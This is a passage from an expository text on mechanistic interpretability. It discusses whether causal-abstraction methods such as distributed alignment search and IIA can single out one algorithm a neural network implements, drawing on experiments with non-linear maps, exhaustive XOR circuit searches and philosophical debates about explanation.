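To test whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. For the simplest, they left the neurons as they were and searched for the best group. The second was a rotation, as in ordinary DAS. The third was a reversible neural network, which can also transform activation space nonlinearly.

The first experiment used a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match. IIA for the algorithm that checks each pair separately fell substantially in the third layer with rotations, but was close to perfect in every layer with the non-linear map. A researcher who used rotations would therefore conclude that the network had combined the two checks by the third layer, while one who used the non-linear map would see no change between layers.

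The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, where chance is 50%. A sufficiently flexible map therefore succeeds even on untrained networks, although rotations had failed on small ones.

Even the non-linear map failed for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, with IIA staying near 50%. The map reached over 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but did not exceed 55% when there were 1,280,000. This suggests that it could memorise a small set of examples but lacked the capacity for a large one. The trained network also makes the task harder, because it gives very similar activations to inputs that have the same results on both equality checks. In the third layer, the activations for the closest two such inputs were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed on at least one check.

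The second set of experiments used the IOI task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The two smallest models never learn the task, and the largest begins to learn it only after about 3,000 training steps. Even so, the non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The table summarises the results for the largest model.

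| Map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Rotation | Roughly follows the model's own accuracy and is nearly perfect only at the end |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes nearly perfect as training progresses |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Nearly perfect at most steps, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |

In these experiments, the ability to do the task must come from the map. But a researcher could reject the algorithm for an untrained model without a new theory, by comparing the algorithm's predictions with the model's unpatched answers. IIA can miss the mismatch because a swap between two different prompts usually creates a new state, which the map can send to an activation that produces the right answer. The results on the trained equality network are more troubling, because that network solves the task and its unpatched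 answers match the algorithm's.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

The theorem depends on very flexible maps, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many rival explanations without using such maps. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, starting with one that computes XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

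They searched in two ways. The first search started with circuits. They ran every subset of neurons and connections as a separate network and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Working forwards from the inputs, they listed every gate consistent with a neuron's activations and with the readings already given to the neurons that feed into it.

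The second way begins with algorithms. The paper lists the 56 formulas equivalent to XOR that can be built from AND, OR and NOT up to a fixed depth. It takes two of them, chosen by hand, and tries placing each formula's intermediate gates on every possible group of neurons. A placement counts if its IIA is 100%.

| Type of explanation | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
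| Gate readings of those circuits | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Perfect placements of the two formulas | 159 |

Both formulas had perfect placements, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

The total depends partly on what counts as a separate explanation. If a neuron that has no effect is added to a circuit that works perfectly, the larger circuit also works perfectly and is counted separately. The two circuits differ only in that neuron, which a minimality test could remove. Some gate readings also conflict because each neuron must be read as having just two values. For example, a neuron that holds *a* + *b* takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It looks like OR with a threshold of 0.5 and like AND with a threshold of 1.5. A variable with three values would describe it better than either gate.

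The perfect placements are harder to dismiss because they matched activations and also passed intervention tests. The problem can also arise without a non-linear map, since the search used groups of ordinary neurons.

### Whether small networks are representative

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks of different sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped large circuits to keep the search manageable.

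If this trend continued, large models would have far more rival explanations. But when the researchers trained a network of fixed size to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to four, with no clear change after that. A language model performs many tasks, so it may have less unused capacity per task than a network trained only on XOR.

XOR is also an unusually easy test to pass, because it has only four inputs before noise is added, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source. Two algorithms that agree on all 16 might disagree on a task with thousands of distinct inputs. Li and colleagues, for instance, could tell two equivalent formulas apart in GPT-2 small, though they did not test every equivalent formula.

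A larger example suggests that the problem persists with realistic data. Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of 3. They searched for circuits only in the last part of the network, where the layers are still tiny, and found 3,209 valid ones. Attaching the complete first part to each of these gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least as many.

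Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales must show why. Their experiments show that perfect circuit accuracy and perfect IIA do not guarantee a unique explanation, but not how often two serious candidate explanations score equally well in a large model.

### Whether control is enough for explanation

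Philosophers had a similar dispute about computers. Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out that an ordinary object passes through many states, which one can label so that they follow the steps of a program. Critics replied that a proper match must also respect cause and effect. David Chalmers, for example, required the parts of the object to affect one another as the parts of the program do. The theorem revives the dispute because its maps meet the causal conditions and still fit any suitable algorithm.

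Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, suggest that one could see the theorem as good news. With a successful map, a researcher knows which activations to set to change "same shape" to "different shape" while leaving other variables alone. On an influential account, explaining something means identifying what one could change to control it. They are therefore inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever such a map exists, though they accept that this clashes with a common intuition.

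They illustrate the clash with a system that judges whether two pairs match. It has two internal parts:

D1 = 1 if the first pair is equal, otherwise 0  
D2 = 1 if the correct answer is yes, otherwise 0  
output = D2

D1 has no effect on the output, but one can still describe the system with two new variables, P and Q. P equals D1, and Q is 1 when D1 and D2 are the same. On ordinary inputs, P indicates whether the first pair is equal, and Q indicates whether the second pair is equal. With these variables, the algorithm that compares P with Q passes every test. The table shows the result of patching P from a source into a base while keeping Q from the base.

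| D1 and D2 in the base | D1 and D2 in the source | D1 and D2 after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

In both rows, the base and the source have the same D2, but the patch changes it. Overwriting D1 alone would never change the output. The map turns a difference in D1 into a change in D2, which makes an idle part look important, much as a parasite feature does.

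Control is thus too weak a standard for deciding which components matter. The patch controls the output, but setting D2 directly would control it just as well. The patch's success also doesn't distinguish this system from one that stores P and Q separately and compares them. This matters to someone who wants to know what would happen if D1 were damaged, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to steer the output.

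### Restricting the maps

Restricting the maps to linear ones excludes this example, because no linear map can pass. In both rows of the table, the source differs from the base by −1 in D1 and 0 in D2. The change made by a linear patch depends only on that difference, so D2 must change by the same amount in both rows. But under the algorithm, D2 must fall in the first row and rise in the second.

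Geiger and colleagues give a reason to prefer linear maps that does not depend on such examples. Later layers can easily read linearly encoded information, so a linear map is more likely to find variables that the network can use. Many experiments on language models rely on this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis.

Allowing only linear maps can also exclude genuine variables. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, to repeat sequences. The networks used a vector's direction to store which symbol occurred and its size to store the symbol's position. Changing one symbol without disturbing the others requires accounting for both size and direction, which a linear map cannot do. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear form in a pretrained large language model, but researchers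 who test only linear maps are unlikely to find one.

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, but once researchers allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to limit the maps' complexity. The parasite features in Llama show that linear maps can also produce false positives, so allowing only linear maps reduces the problem but does not solve it.

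Researchers had earlier faced the same difficulty with probes, classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable itself. Some researchers proposed measuring how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, and others weighing its accuracy against its complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never settled.

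Researchers can report results for maps of several sizes, on both trained and untrained networks. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a rotation distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, but the eight-layer map scored nearly 100% on both, so its score gave no information about the effect of training. Sutter and colleagues say that such results incline them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot justify this formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can partly learn the task.

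### Generalisation to new inputs

Geiger and colleagues think that a contrived map lacks predictive power. They imagine a child who can judge whether two pairs of shapes or faces match. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. A failure on arrows would suggest that the child had learned something narrower. Similarly, an explanation of a network should predict what the network will do on inputs that researchers didn't use to find the explanation.

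The IOI experiments partly support this proposal. When the training and test prompts used different names, the non-linear map failed, with low IIA on the test prompts. The lookup table in the XOR example would also fail on new inputs, because it has no entries for them. Geiger and colleagues also cite positive evidence for simpler maps. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. One task asks whether a price lies between two others, and an altered version might give the prices in a different currency.

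However, how much a test reveals depends on how new its inputs are. The maps for untrained Pythia models scored 100% on test prompts not used in training, so an ordinary split between training and test data did not reveal the problem. It did not reveal the problem with the carry map in Llama either. A stronger test changes something that the map could not have learned in training, such as the names or the task. Feucht and colleagues did this with swaps between sums and questions about months.

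An explanation that fails to generalise may still be correct, because a network may use one method for a narrow range of inputs and another method elsewhere. A correct explanation of the first method should then fail outside that range, so the researcher needs to state the range in advance.

### Whether several explanations are a defect

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether uniqueness matters. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the same motion in terms of different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. One could likewise accept several explanations of a network, provided that each predicts its behaviour and helps people control it.

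This is a reasonable answer when the explanations have the same practical implications for researchers, but many of the rival explanations in these experiments do not. If two of the 85 circuits identify different neurons as enough to compute XOR, for example, deleting the neurons outside one circuit may destroy the other. In a larger model, the choice of explanation could determine which parts an engineer prunes, edits or monitors.

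The answer is also weaker against the theorem than against the search. Narrowing the options to a few formulas for XOR still excludes most possible accounts of the network. But if every algorithm that solves the task passes the test, we learn nothing from a pass beyond the fact that the network solves the task. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to pass several different tests and to give a causal reason for leaving components out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because the sparsest circuit may have only one neuron fewer than a completely different one.

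### Which claims an intervention supports

Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions helps distinguish different claims that can all be made with the word "explains". The lowest level is about association, or what to expect after observing something. The next is about what happens after an intervention, and the highest is about counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from a lower level does not generally settle a question at a higher one.

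D1 resembles L2 in the adding network. It always matches the answer to "is the first pair equal?", which is an association, but setting it to 0 or 1 never affects the output, which is an interventional fact. Rerunning the system on any particular input with only D1 changed also shows the counterfactual result: the output would have been the same.

The claim that P affects the output is also about an intervention, but that intervention may change D2 as well as D1. The claim is true under that description, but it does not support the claim that D1 affects the output. We can use the hierarchy to determine what kind of evidence a claim needs, but not which variables to use. A high IIA does not show what a component contributed on a particular prompt, or rule out that a rival algorithm would also have passed.

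Comparing networks with each other still requires choosing a class of maps. Suppose we call two networks equivalent if the same algorithms fit both, without deciding which algorithm is correct. With unrestricted maps, any two networks that solve the same task and meet the theorem's assumptions would count as equivalent, at least for algorithms small enough to fit in both. With linear maps, the system that contains D1 and D2 is not equivalent to one that stores P and Q separately, because a linear patch of P can succeed only in the second.
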